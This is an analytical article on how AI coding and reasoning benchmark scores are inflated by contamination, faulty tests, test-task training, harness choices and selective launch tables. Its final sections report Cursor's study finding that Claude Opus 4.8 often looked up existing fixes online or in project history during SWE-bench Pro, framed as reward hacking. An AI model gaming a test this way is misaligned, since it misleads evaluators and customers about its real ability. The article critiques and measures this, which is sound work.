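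### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers select 500 sound tasks from the original benchmark. In February 2026, it stopped reporting scores on the test after an audit found contamination and faulty grading.

OpenAI looked for contamination by having GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for a bug in Django, a tool for building websites, after receiving a fragment of the task description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the changed code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, reproduced details of the description and the fix, including line numbers. GPT-5 had the correct fixes and could have revealed them, so another model checked the strongest cases for hints.

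All three models had evidently trained on some of the answers. They could have done so without training on the benchmark itself, because the fixes are in Django's public history and the task's ID contains the number of the code change. OpenAI gives examples but doesn't say how many tasks this worked for, so we can't tell from the audit how many points the models gained.

The grading audit covered the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and OpenAI concluded that at least 82 (59.4%) were seriously flawed. In 35.5% of the 138, the automated tests required details that the task didn't specify. In 18.8%, they checked for features that the description didn't mention. A further 5.1% had other faults.

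The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that o3 often failed. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If the rest are sound, a model that solved all of them and none of the flawed ones would score 83.6%. The best reported score was already 80.9%, which left little room for honest improvement.

### Why passing a faulty test can indicate memory

One Django task shows how flawed tests and training-data contamination interact. Its tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, a name that the task description doesn't clearly ask for. A programmer could fix the described problem and still fail by giving the parameter a different name. GPT-5.2 passed. In the reasoning it wrote before its answer, it mentioned that an `edit_only` parameter might have been added around Django 4.1, which is correct. The task was one of 31 that GPT-5.2 solved although OpenAI considered them almost impossible.

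Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model without knowledge of the fix would choose the required name once in 100 attempts, and a model that had memorized the fix would choose it 60 times in 100. A pass would then multiply by 60 the odds that the model had memorized the fix. The inference is weaker when the name is easy to guess. In another flawed task, for example, the tests require a function called `get_annotation`, which a model might well choose without having memorized the fix.

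Faulty grading is a separate problem from contamination, since a test can have faults even if no model has trained on its answers, and contamination can occur with a perfect test. The effect of a fault depends on its type.

| Fault | A model that solves the described problem | A model that has memorized the original fix |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand an unstated detail | Usually fails | Passes |
| Tests check an undescribed feature | Usually fails | Passes |
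| Tests check too little | Passes, even with an incomplete fix | Passes |

In the top two rows, the test is faulty, so a model that solves the problem itself fails while one that has already seen the answer passes. In the bottom row, a pass doesn't show whether the model had memorized the answer.

### Broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro

In February, OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes this Scale AI benchmark as having 731 public tasks in four programming languages. OpenAI had found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro too, but it was rarer and no model could reproduce a complete fix.

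OpenAI withdrew the advice in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher classified 200 of those as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and classified 249 as broken, or 34.1%. A separate audit, which a user of the forum LessWrong described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable, some because their tests require exact class names.

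The 30% estimate concerns faulty tasks, not contamination, but it raises a question about the scores. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, leaving about 144 failed tasks. Even if all of those tasks were broken, the top-scoring model must have passed at least 56 of the 200 tasks that the agents' review classified as broken, or at least 105 of the 249 that the engineers classified as broken.

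Tests that check too little explain some of these passes. The agents found this fault in about 30 tasks and the engineers in about 69. That still leaves at least 26 passes by the agents' count, or 36 by the engineers', on tasks with overly strict tests, missing requirements or misleading instructions. A good model may have inferred the missing requirements from the surrounding code or memorized the original fix. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories during the test.

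## Can a model be fitted to a benchmark without seeing its answers?

A developer can remove every leaked question from its training data and still prepare a model for a particular benchmark. If the benchmark is multiple-choice, for example, the developer can train the model on thousands of other multiple-choice questions. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call this "training on the test task", a term they use for any practice that draws on knowledge of a test's tasks during training. They consider it acceptable or at least unavoidable, but *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) calls nearly the same practice "biased overtraining" and counts it as a way to cheat on an evaluation.

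### Older and newer models after the same training

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues studied 56 base models, LLMs that have not gone through post-training. They suspected that models from late 2023 onwards had been trained more on tasks like those in the tests, because developers began to report methods for doing this around that time. Qwen's developers, for instance, added instruction data (requests with good responses) to the first stage of training. The developers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their training text to look more like question-answering tasks.

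A newer model may also score higher simply because its developer spent more computing power on it. To separate the two effects, the researchers fitted this formula to the models' scores:

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

A is the model's accuracy and C is the computing power used to train it. Below the threshold $c_e$, models do no better than guessing, which earns a score of r. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average lead of newer models over older ones trained with the same computing power. This lead was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM-8K.

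The researchers then gave all 56 models the same extra training and tested them again. The training used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM-8K. Afterward, the newer models' lead was small and no longer statistically significant. The older models gained far more from the extra training, and some went from chance-level to respectable scores. This is what one would expect if the newer models had already been trained on similar questions.

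As a check, the researchers recreated the gap using only older models by training copies of them on the same practice material. The copies beat the originals by slightly more than the newer models had. After further training on practice material for both groups, the difference disappeared again.

Leaked answers could also have given the newer models a lead, but another experiment makes this unlikely to be the main reason. It used ARC and HellaSwag, two tests whose questions have four possible answers. Testers usually calculate which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question, without listing the options. Newer models did no better than older ones on this version. When the researchers listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does, the newer models took a large lead. Their lead on MMLU vanished when the researchers stopped listing the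 options. Memorized answers should have helped in both versions. The newer models had mostly become better at answering multiple-choice questions and did not necessarily know more.

Equal preparation also changed the models' rankings. Models moved by an average of 7.7 places on GSM-8K (and by as many as 21) and 4.8 places on MMLU.

These results concern progress at a fixed amount of computing power. Developers were also using more computing power, and the gains from that remained after the adjustment. Llama 3 8B also closely matched the much larger Llama 2 70B, which had required similar computing power to train, and users benefited because the smaller model is much cheaper to run.

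### What later studies added

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) applied the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They trained every model separately for every benchmark, producing 1,464 versions, and measured how similarly the benchmarks ranked the models. Their measure, Kendall's τ, is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Its average was 0.52 before the training and 0.76 after it. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks put an average of 76% of model pairs in the same order before the training and 88% after it.

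Much of the disagreement between benchmarks therefore came from unequal practice, although people often attribute it to differences in the models' talents. However, none of the 61 models had more than 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the models at the top of public rankings. Zhang and colleagues also say that their method measures what a model could achieve after further training. Someone who wants to use a model as it is still needs the ordinary score.

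The method requires suitable practice material. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found that one small Qwen model's accuracy on MATH-500 varied by over 16% depending on the practice set. They propose an alternative that needs only one solved example. The model first practises on that example to learn the format. It then answers each of the benchmark's own questions many times, and the training rewards the answer it gives most often, whether or not that answer is correct.

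This preparation fits a model to a benchmark almost without using its answers. Several research groups had published versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained for reasoning, and by the groups' own figures these beat the original by an average of 27 percentage points. When Wang and Heckel gave all the models, including the original, the same preparation, the gap nearly vanished. They conclude that many reported gains in reasoning came from familiarity with the task.

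That conclusion may be partly wrong for this family of models. Wu, Zhang and colleagues had found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete more than half of the truncated questions in MATH-500, so the preparation may have helped it retrieve answers it had memorized. Wang and Heckel tried training on one half of the test and scoring the other half, and the results hardly differed, but this doesn't rule out memorization because both halves had been public for years. They also saw a similar pattern in Llama models, which is better evidence because those models had shown little sign of having memorized the test.

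One exception is DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a model trained on a stronger model's output. It kept its lead after every model had received the same preparation, so special training can improve a model in ways that a little practice with the test doesn't.

### Practice tasks with automatic graders

Developers now have a strong reason to produce tasks that look like benchmarks. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a model attempts a task many times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. This requires many tasks that a program can grade, and a static benchmark consists of such tasks, so developers can use it as a template. If a developer keeps the format and the type of grader but writes new problems, the resulting training tasks, usually called environments, closely resemble the test but contain none of its questions.

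Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote in *2025 LLM Year in Review* (December 2025) that teams at AI laboratories inevitably build training environments close to the areas that benchmarks cover, and that their models become unusually good there. He called training on the test set "a new art form" and said he had lost trust in benchmarks during the year. Karpathy is an informed insider, but he gives no figures and doesn't name a company.

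Hill-climbing means repeatedly changing a model and keeping whatever raises its score. In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, Lambert (2026) says that this is expensive, but that developers have a much clearer recipe for it than anyone has for creating a meaningful benchmark at the frontier. If he is right, developers can fit models to tests faster than others can write good new tests.

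Checks for leaked questions are not designed to find this kind of practice. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) presents 1,535 training tasks for models that work by typing commands into a computer. Its researchers compared every task with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, including three versions of Terminal-Bench, which tests the same kind of work. They searched for matching passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning, which is more thorough than many filters that miss reworded questions. But they were looking for reused or closely paraphrased problems, so a new problem that exercises the same skill in the same format should pass. A developer can therefore train a model intensively for a test and still truthfully report that its training data contains no leaked questions.

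### Choosing training data by benchmark score

Benchmarks can also shape a model even when no training task resembles them, because developers use scores to decide what to train on. *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection* (2025) describes a typical procedure. The researchers train one model for each set of choices they want to compare, test the models on several benchmarks, rank them for each benchmark and language, and average the ranks. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report that the developers of Llama 3 and Gemma also used extensive benchmark tests to choose their mixtures of training data.

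A team needs some way to judge its training data, and choosing a mixture by its test score can't reveal many answers. Picking the best of 16 mixtures conveys at most four bits of information about the test, while the answer key to 500 questions with four options contains 1,000 bits. But four bits are enough to identify the mixture with the most exam-like text, so the developer may believe it has found better data when it has mainly found more practice material. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect this happened with some well-known "high-quality" datasets. The best dataset in one competition, for example, came from a filter that used a popular post-training dataset as its example of good text.

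Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Releasing the checkpoint with the highest benchmark score is a form of best-of-N selection, like choosing among private variants on the Arena.

In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) studied how to make such decisions more reliable, using 26 small models and 80 tasks in four languages. They looked for ways of testing whose scores improve steadily during training, differ from random guessing, and rank the models consistently. This helps a team avoid reacting to noise, but it doesn't show that a higher score means a more useful model, because a score can also rise steadily as a model learns the test's format.

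### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Fitting a model to a private benchmark is easier with access to it, which is why OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath caused a dispute. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems that the research institute Epoch AI announced in November 2024. According to Fortune (2025), models such as GPT-4 and Gemini solved less than 2% of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced its o3 model with a score of just over 25%. Epoch publicly acknowledged OpenAI's support for the benchmark only after that announcement.

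The LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about the funding. Epoch had told them to keep the problems off email and shared online editors, and they had signed confidentiality agreements, so it was natural to assume that no AI company would see the problems.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had access to the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was still completing. Epoch could test any company's models but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

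Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologized. He said the contract had prevented Epoch from revealing OpenAI's role until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. The contract explains Epoch's public silence better than its silence towards the mathematicians, because, as Epoch acknowledged, the agreement did not stop it from telling them that an AI company was paying.

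Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that o3's score was genuine but said that Epoch had not yet verified it. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* reports that when Epoch tested the released o3 in April 2025, the model did worse than OpenAI had claimed.

Critics in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that a company that holds the problems can keep a promise not to train on them and still test hundreds of small experimental models on them, keeping whatever works. Its competitors have to wait for Epoch to test a finished model. OpenAI said it had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all. This is plausible for o3 because it was announced only a few weeks after the benchmark, but outsiders can't check it.

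They can check whether OpenAI's models do better on the problems whose solutions the company has. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives these results for GPT-5.4 Pro. Tier 4 contains the hardest problems.

| Problems | OpenAI has the solutions | Epoch holds the solutions back |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

Neither difference is statistically significant, and the one in Tier 4 goes in the opposite direction from what cheating would produce. GPT-5 Pro, an earlier model, shows no sign of cheating either, since five of the eight Tier 4 problems it solved were among the 20 held back, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. But the sets are small, and the ten-point difference in Tiers 1–3 has a standard error of about 7.5 points, so the figures are compatible with no advantage or with one of 20 points. They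 also come from the old version of the benchmark, which Epoch replaced in June 2026 with one that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

Even a much larger comparison would settle only whether OpenAI had used the solutions. The held-back problems resemble the others in style, difficulty and form of answer, so a model that had practised on FrontierMath-like problems would do better on both groups, and the gap between its scores on them would stay near zero.

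Epoch AI has since adopted different terms for a newer set of unsolved problems. According to its *FrontierMath* page, companies can pay for access to the programs that check solutions, and Epoch promises to grant access uniformly, without giving any company exclusive access.

### When practice is real improvement

The best defence of training on the test task is that models learn through practice. People want software that fixes bugs, and a model trained on thousands of bugs like those in a good benchmark should get better at fixing bugs. A developer that refused to do this for the sake of the benchmark would be selling a worse product.

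Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues partly accept this defence. They compare training on the test task to preparing for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage, and the organizers didn't forbid such training afterwards. Athletes came to see it as a good way to train. A weakness of the comparison is that the runners were training for the races that mattered, while customers use models for tasks outside the benchmark. Practice for the test helps customers only if it also improves the model's performance on those tasks.

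This suggests counting a gain on a benchmark as improvement only to the extent that it carries over to a different test of the same skill, and counting the rest as overfitting.

Suppose a developer wants to make a model better at fixing bugs. Test A is a public bug-fixing benchmark. Test B also asks for bug fixes, but other people wrote it, using different projects and a different format, and the developer has never used it for training or to make decisions. The developer trains three copies of the model for the same length of time, one on general material and the other two each on a different set of tasks that resemble test A. The following results are invented.

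| Copy | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| General material | 54% | 43% |
| First set of practice tasks | 70% | 55% |
| Second set of practice tasks | 70% | 44% |

Compared with general training, each practice set adds 16 points on test A. On test B, the first adds 12 points, so three quarters of its gain carries over, while the second adds only 1 point. If each test has 500 tasks, chance typically moves the difference between two scores by about 3 points, so the 12-point gain is almost certainly real, but the 1-point gain may be due to chance.

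On a leaderboard based on test A, the two practised copies would tie. Both would rank above a competitor that scores 66% on test A and 53% on test B, although this competitor is clearly better at unfamiliar bugs than the copy trained on the second set.

The copy trained on general material serves as a comparison, because more training of any kind might raise both scores. The developer also shouldn't expect exactly 100% of the gain to carry over, since a point may be harder to gain on one test than on the other. Comparing practice sets with each other is therefore safer than relying heavily on a single percentage.

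Whether a gain counts as overfitting also depends on what skill the benchmark is meant to measure. In the experiments with ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models' lead carried over from MMLU to other multiple-choice tests, but it disappeared when the prompts didn't list the answer options. If MMLU is meant to measure knowledge, most of that lead was overfitting, though someone who needs a model to take multiple-choice exams could fairly call it an improvement.

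Test B therefore has to differ from test A but measure the same skill. A new edition of the same benchmark is too similar, because practice with the format helps on both editions. A test can also be too different. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes experiments in which small, older models were trained on nine benchmarks and tested on a tenth. The T5 models among them did well on the nine and much worse on the tenth. This is a reason to be wary of high scores on familiar tests, but if the tenth benchmark requires a different skill, there was little reason to expect a gain on it.

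A low score on test B can also be misleading if the model isn't used to the format. Wang and Heckel found that base models scored poorly at first on a test of clinical decisions, but after preparation their accuracy was comparable to that of human doctors. One remedy is to give all the copies the same short practice in test B's format before comparing them. Any remaining difference is then more likely to come from the skill itself.

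## How much of a score comes from the test setup?

A model can get very different scores on the same benchmark even if nobody has trained it for the test. Many current benchmarks consist of long tasks, such as fixing a bug or playing a game, and the tester must decide how long the model may work, which tools it may use and how much it can remember. Each of these choices can change the score.

| Choice | Why it changes the score |
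|---|---|
| Harness | It determines what the model sees, what it remembers and which actions it can take |
| Reasoning effort | At a higher setting, the model usually writes more reasoning before it acts |
| Number of attempts | A model that may try again has more chances to succeed |
| Majority voting | The model answers several times, and only its most common answer counts |
| Tools | A model that can run code doesn't have to do every calculation in text |
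| Time and turn limits | A slow model fails tasks that it would have finished |
| Internet access | The model can look up facts, and sometimes the answer itself |

### Attempts, votes and time limits

Suppose a model has a 40% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt. With one attempt, its expected score is 40%. If it gets five attempts and any success counts, it fails only if all five fail, which has a probability of 0.6⁵, or about 8%, so its expected score is about 92%.

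Majority voting can raise or lower the score. If the model makes the same mistake every time it is wrong, the correct answer needs three of the five votes, and the expected score drops to 32%. If its wrong answers all differ, two votes are enough, and the score rises to at least 66%.

Real attempts aren't independent, because some tasks are harder than others. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch post for its newest flagship, reports results on SRE-Bench, which tests whether models can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. The previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If every attempt at every task had a 55.9% chance of success, four attempts would have raised the score to 96%, so Sol evidently kept failing the same tasks.

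Astra solved 88.0% in one attempt and 99.2% within four. Comparing its four-attempt score with Sol's single-attempt score would increase its lead from 32 points to 43. OpenAI avoided this by giving both figures for both models and using the single-attempt scores in its table.

Google averages several trials on small benchmarks, according to its evaluation notes for *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite*, a smaller model. Averaging reduces noise without inflating the score. Publishing the highest of several runs would be best-of-N selection, as with private variants on the Arena.

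Limits on the number of turns can affect a model's score as much as the number of attempts. OpenAI built a security test from 20 recent browser vulnerabilities and allowed each model 300 turns. Sol scored 5.5%, but it scored 11.5% at similar settings when it hit the limit less often. OpenAI's table shows the 5.5% next to Astra's 39.0%, and OpenAI notes in a footnote that real customers wouldn't face such a limit.

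### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions. Players have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things, and a model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, the foundation that runs the benchmark published the model's results in two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on games that are not public:

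| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Most reports compared the best score in each harness, 62.7% and 99.9%. Those two scores come from different effort settings, but the gap is almost as large at maximum effort, where the scores are 62.7% and 98.6%.

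The harnesses differ in how much of its earlier work the model can see. In July, after Sol had done badly in the official harness, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that this harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

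The Provider Adapter keeps the private reasoning and, when the conversation gets too long, replaces the earlier part with a summary (compaction). Astra doesn't have to work out the game again at every turn, which probably explains why its 99.9% run cost less ($18,817) than its 62.7% run ($26,098). The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning switched off than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

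Even so, the harness can't explain all of Astra's success. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI enabled retained reasoning and compaction. Astra scored much higher than 38.3% even in the Standard harness, although on a different set of games.

OpenAI's launch table compared Astra's score of 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two models had been tested with different harnesses. A footnote disclosed that Astra had used OpenAI's harness but did not mention that Sol had used the Standard one. The Next Web, which had repeated the comparison in its launch coverage, later explained that Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8% on the same harness, still a lead of about 55 points.

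### A common harness or the product as sold?

The argument for a common harness is that when every model gets the same interface, a higher score is more likely to come from the model than from the software around it. ARC Prize also considers deciding which notes to keep part of the test, and believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should manage under those conditions. SWE-bench's developers added a leaderboard on which every model uses the same minimal harness for similar reasons, since their main leaderboard mixed simple agents with systems that make several attempts and review them.

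OpenAI argues for testing the product as sold. It trains its models to keep their reasoning during a task, and they work this way in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product, so a harness that discards the reasoning tests them in a condition most customers will never encounter. This is a strong argument, and it shows that using the same harness for every model can still favor one company's models over another's. The two settings are also ordinary features that any developer can use through OpenAI's programming interface.

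A score for a whole product doesn't show how much the model contributed. Strands Agents, a team that makes open-source agent software, claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 in the team's harness, compared with 30.16% on the leaderboard. The 99.95% figure is self-reported, and it isn't directly comparable with Astra's if the team used the public games. But if Opus 5 can also get close to 100% with a suitable harness, Astra's 99.9% is little evidence that Astra is the better model.

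The result with each developer's own harness is more useful to someone choosing between finished products. A company building its own software around a model learns more from the common harness, as long as that harness doesn't disable features the company would use. ARC Prize now publishes both results and labels them. It also says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI, so the higher score doesn't settle that question.

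Arena includes the harness in an entry's name. It added "gpt-5.5-xhigh (codex-harness)" to its coding leaderboard on 14 May 2026. It added "gpt-5.6-sol-xhigh (codex-harness)" on 10 July and a plain "gpt-5.6-sol-xhigh" on 31 July. Both Sol entries use the same reasoning effort, so the gap between their scores is a reasonable estimate of how much voters value what Codex adds. This comparison wouldn't work for GPT-5.5, because the plain version Arena added in April uses "high" effort, one setting lower.

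### Four coding models in one week

Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released new models in the first days of September 2026. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) compared their launch scores on DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 came first, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 last. The figures below come from OpenAI's launch table, except Muse Spark's score, which comes from Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3*.

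| Benchmark | Muse Spark 1.3 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 75.4% | 74.1% | 73.8% | 67.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | – | 57.9% | 19.1% | 55.8% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Extended | – | 64.5% | 56.3% | 63.6% |

Meta's lead over Astra on DeepSWE is 1.3 points, or between one and two tasks. According to Epoch AI, the public DeepSWE leaderboard runs every model four times, and its score is the share of attempts that pass. With four runs, chance can typically move a score by up to 2 points, so these figures don't show which of the top three models is best. Fable 5.1's deficit of 6 to 8 points is harder to attribute to chance.

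Marie warns that the four scores don't come from one controlled experiment. The mismatch is smaller for Meta's score than this suggests. Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4* (2026) reports that Meta ran its model in the same harness as the leaderboard and took its competitors' scores from the leaderboard. But Meta gave no margin of error, and the leaderboard did not yet list Muse Spark on 4 September.

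TechRepublic's *Meta Says Muse Spark 1.3 Beats GPT-5.6 Sol at Coding* notes that Meta had also used the model's "max" setting, which it was still holding back for safety testing. Customers couldn't buy that setting yet, so the 75.4% was not a score for the product as sold.

The other rows show how much a comparison between models depends on the benchmark. Gemini 3.8 Flash roughly ties with Astra on DeepSWE but trails it by almost 39 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* highlights DeepSWE, where this relatively small model beats most larger ones. The claim is accurate, but it would mislead someone who needs a model for the kind of work in Terminal-Bench.

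### Choosing the rows and columns of a launch table

The company that publishes a launch table chooses which benchmarks and models to include. Meta compared Muse Spark 1.3 with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 but left out Anthropic's Fable models. Fable 5.1 was only days old, but Fable 5 had been on the Arena since June. Leaving them out made no difference on DeepSWE, where both scored lower than Muse Spark. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, however, Fable 5.1 led with 66 points, and the version of Muse Spark that customers could use scored 61.

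Companies also list tests they don't win. Muse Spark trails at least one competitor on six of the 11 benchmarks in Meta's table, and OpenAI included Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge on which Astra scored 57.2% and Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. But OpenAI's table has no Fable 5.1 score for the Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index, which Fable 5.1 led with 70 points to Astra's 67, according to The Next Web. The score may not have been available when OpenAI compiled the table.

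The way a test awards credit can also determine which model scores higher. OSWorld 2.0 asks models to carry out tasks on a computer. With partial credit for unfinished tasks, Opus 5 beats Muse Spark 68.3% to 66.9% in Meta's table. If only finished tasks count, Muse Spark wins 32.0% to 31.4%.

Scores from different launch tables are even harder to compare. Opus 5 gets 75.4% on OSWorld 2.0 in Anthropic's and Google's tables, 70.2% in OpenAI's, which uses only tasks that work offline, and 68.3% in Meta's. The differences are larger on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows:

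| Table | New model | Opus 5 in the same table | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra: 41.4% | 26.9% | +14.5 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.3: 49.6% | 50.3% | −0.7 |

Muse Spark's reported score is 8 points higher than Astra's, but the two companies evidently ran different versions of the test or used different setups. Astra is far ahead of Opus 5 in its developer's table, while Muse Spark is slightly behind Opus 5 in Meta's. Comparing each model with Opus 5 gives a better idea of their order than comparing their scores directly, although it won't be reliable if the setups favour different models.

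Marie is mainly concerned that a company can test its new model with the latest harness and carefully chosen settings, then use older or lower-effort scores for everyone else. Some companies try to avoid this. Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology*, written for the first Muse Spark, says the company used the highest reasoning effort for all models and took the more favourable of a competitor's own score and Meta's reproduction. For coding and agent benchmarks, though, Meta relied mainly on competitors' reported scores.

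OpenAI says its launch scores for Astra are "the maximum at any effort". Picking the maximum is also best-of-N selection, but it made little difference on ARC-AGI-3, where the adapter's best score was 1.3 points above its score at maximum effort.

Some of the figures also changed after publication. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the launch post. Astra's rate of hallucinations (false statements) on an internal test went from 4.2% to 2% within hours and then back to 4.2%. On the hardest FrontierMath problems, OpenAI lowered Fable 5.1's score from 87.8% to 78%, then raised it to 83%, and its page later showed 87.8% again. These percentages all fit a set of 41 problems, so the initial drop corresponds to only four problems.

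Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under different conditions to get the highest score. They complained that OpenAI's technical documentation didn't give the number of questions in the hallucination test. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, was less suspicious. He told Forlini that the model version, harness and grading often change in the last days before a launch.

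OpenAI said it had made corrections to give its best estimate of the available models' performance. The reversals fit this explanation better than a simple plan to inflate Astra's scores. Some changes helped Anthropic, whose two models gained 1.5 and 1.9 points on a health benchmark. But without a record of what OpenAI changed in each test, outsiders can't tell a correction from a favourable rerun.

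### Models that look up the answer

Internet access can help a model by letting it look up how a tool works, as a programmer might. It causes a problem when the benchmark consists of old bugs, because the correct fixes may already be online. A model can then find the answer during the test even if its training data contained no test questions.

Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0% on SWE-bench Pro when testers restricted its internet access. This is a loss of 14.1 percentage points, or about 16% of the original score. The result has been widely repeated, and Geeky Gadgets called it a "14% decline" without explaining whether it meant points or per cent. The original study is by Cursor, which makes programming software and its own coding model, Composer.

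Cursor blocked all network access except for downloads of software packages from approved sites. It also removed each project's version history, which in some cases contained the later fix. The 14.1 points are therefore the combined effect of both measures.

Before changing the harness, Cursor had another AI agent read the records of 731 attempts by Opus 4.8 without telling it which had passed. The agent classified 63% of the successful solutions as retrieved rather than worked out. In 57% of all attempts, Opus found the fix on the public web, and in 9% it found the fix in the project's history.

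Opus looked up the fix in 63% of its successes, or about 55% of all tasks, but its score fell by only 14.1 points when Cursor blocked these sources. This suggests that Opus could solve roughly three quarters of those tasks without looking up the fix, though it may have remembered some of the answers from training. The restrictions may also have blocked some legitimate help, such as online documentation, so the drop may not be due entirely to copied answers.

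Cursor repeated the comparison on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages:

| Model | Ordinary harness | Strict harness | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 |

Opus 4.8 leads Opus 4.6 by about 15 points in the ordinary harness but by only 6 in the strict one, so more than half of the apparent progress disappears. Composer and GPT-5.4 also change places, so a company choosing between them by the ordinary score would have picked the model that was worse at solving the tasks without those sources.

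Cursor has a commercial interest in such comparisons and uses the article to recommend its own private benchmark. But its own model, Composer, had the largest loss on SWE-bench Pro, 20.7 points. The size of the effect also depends on the instructions. Jain found that models looked for existing answers more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping.

Looking up a fix isn't always cheating. Programmers normally use an existing solution when they find one, and some benchmarks are meant to test how well a model uses everything available. But a score that includes looked-up fixes is misleading when readers take it as a measure of how well a model solves new bugs. DeepSWE reduces this risk by using newly written tasks, whose solutions nobody has added to the public projects, and by giving the models no internet access.

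### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

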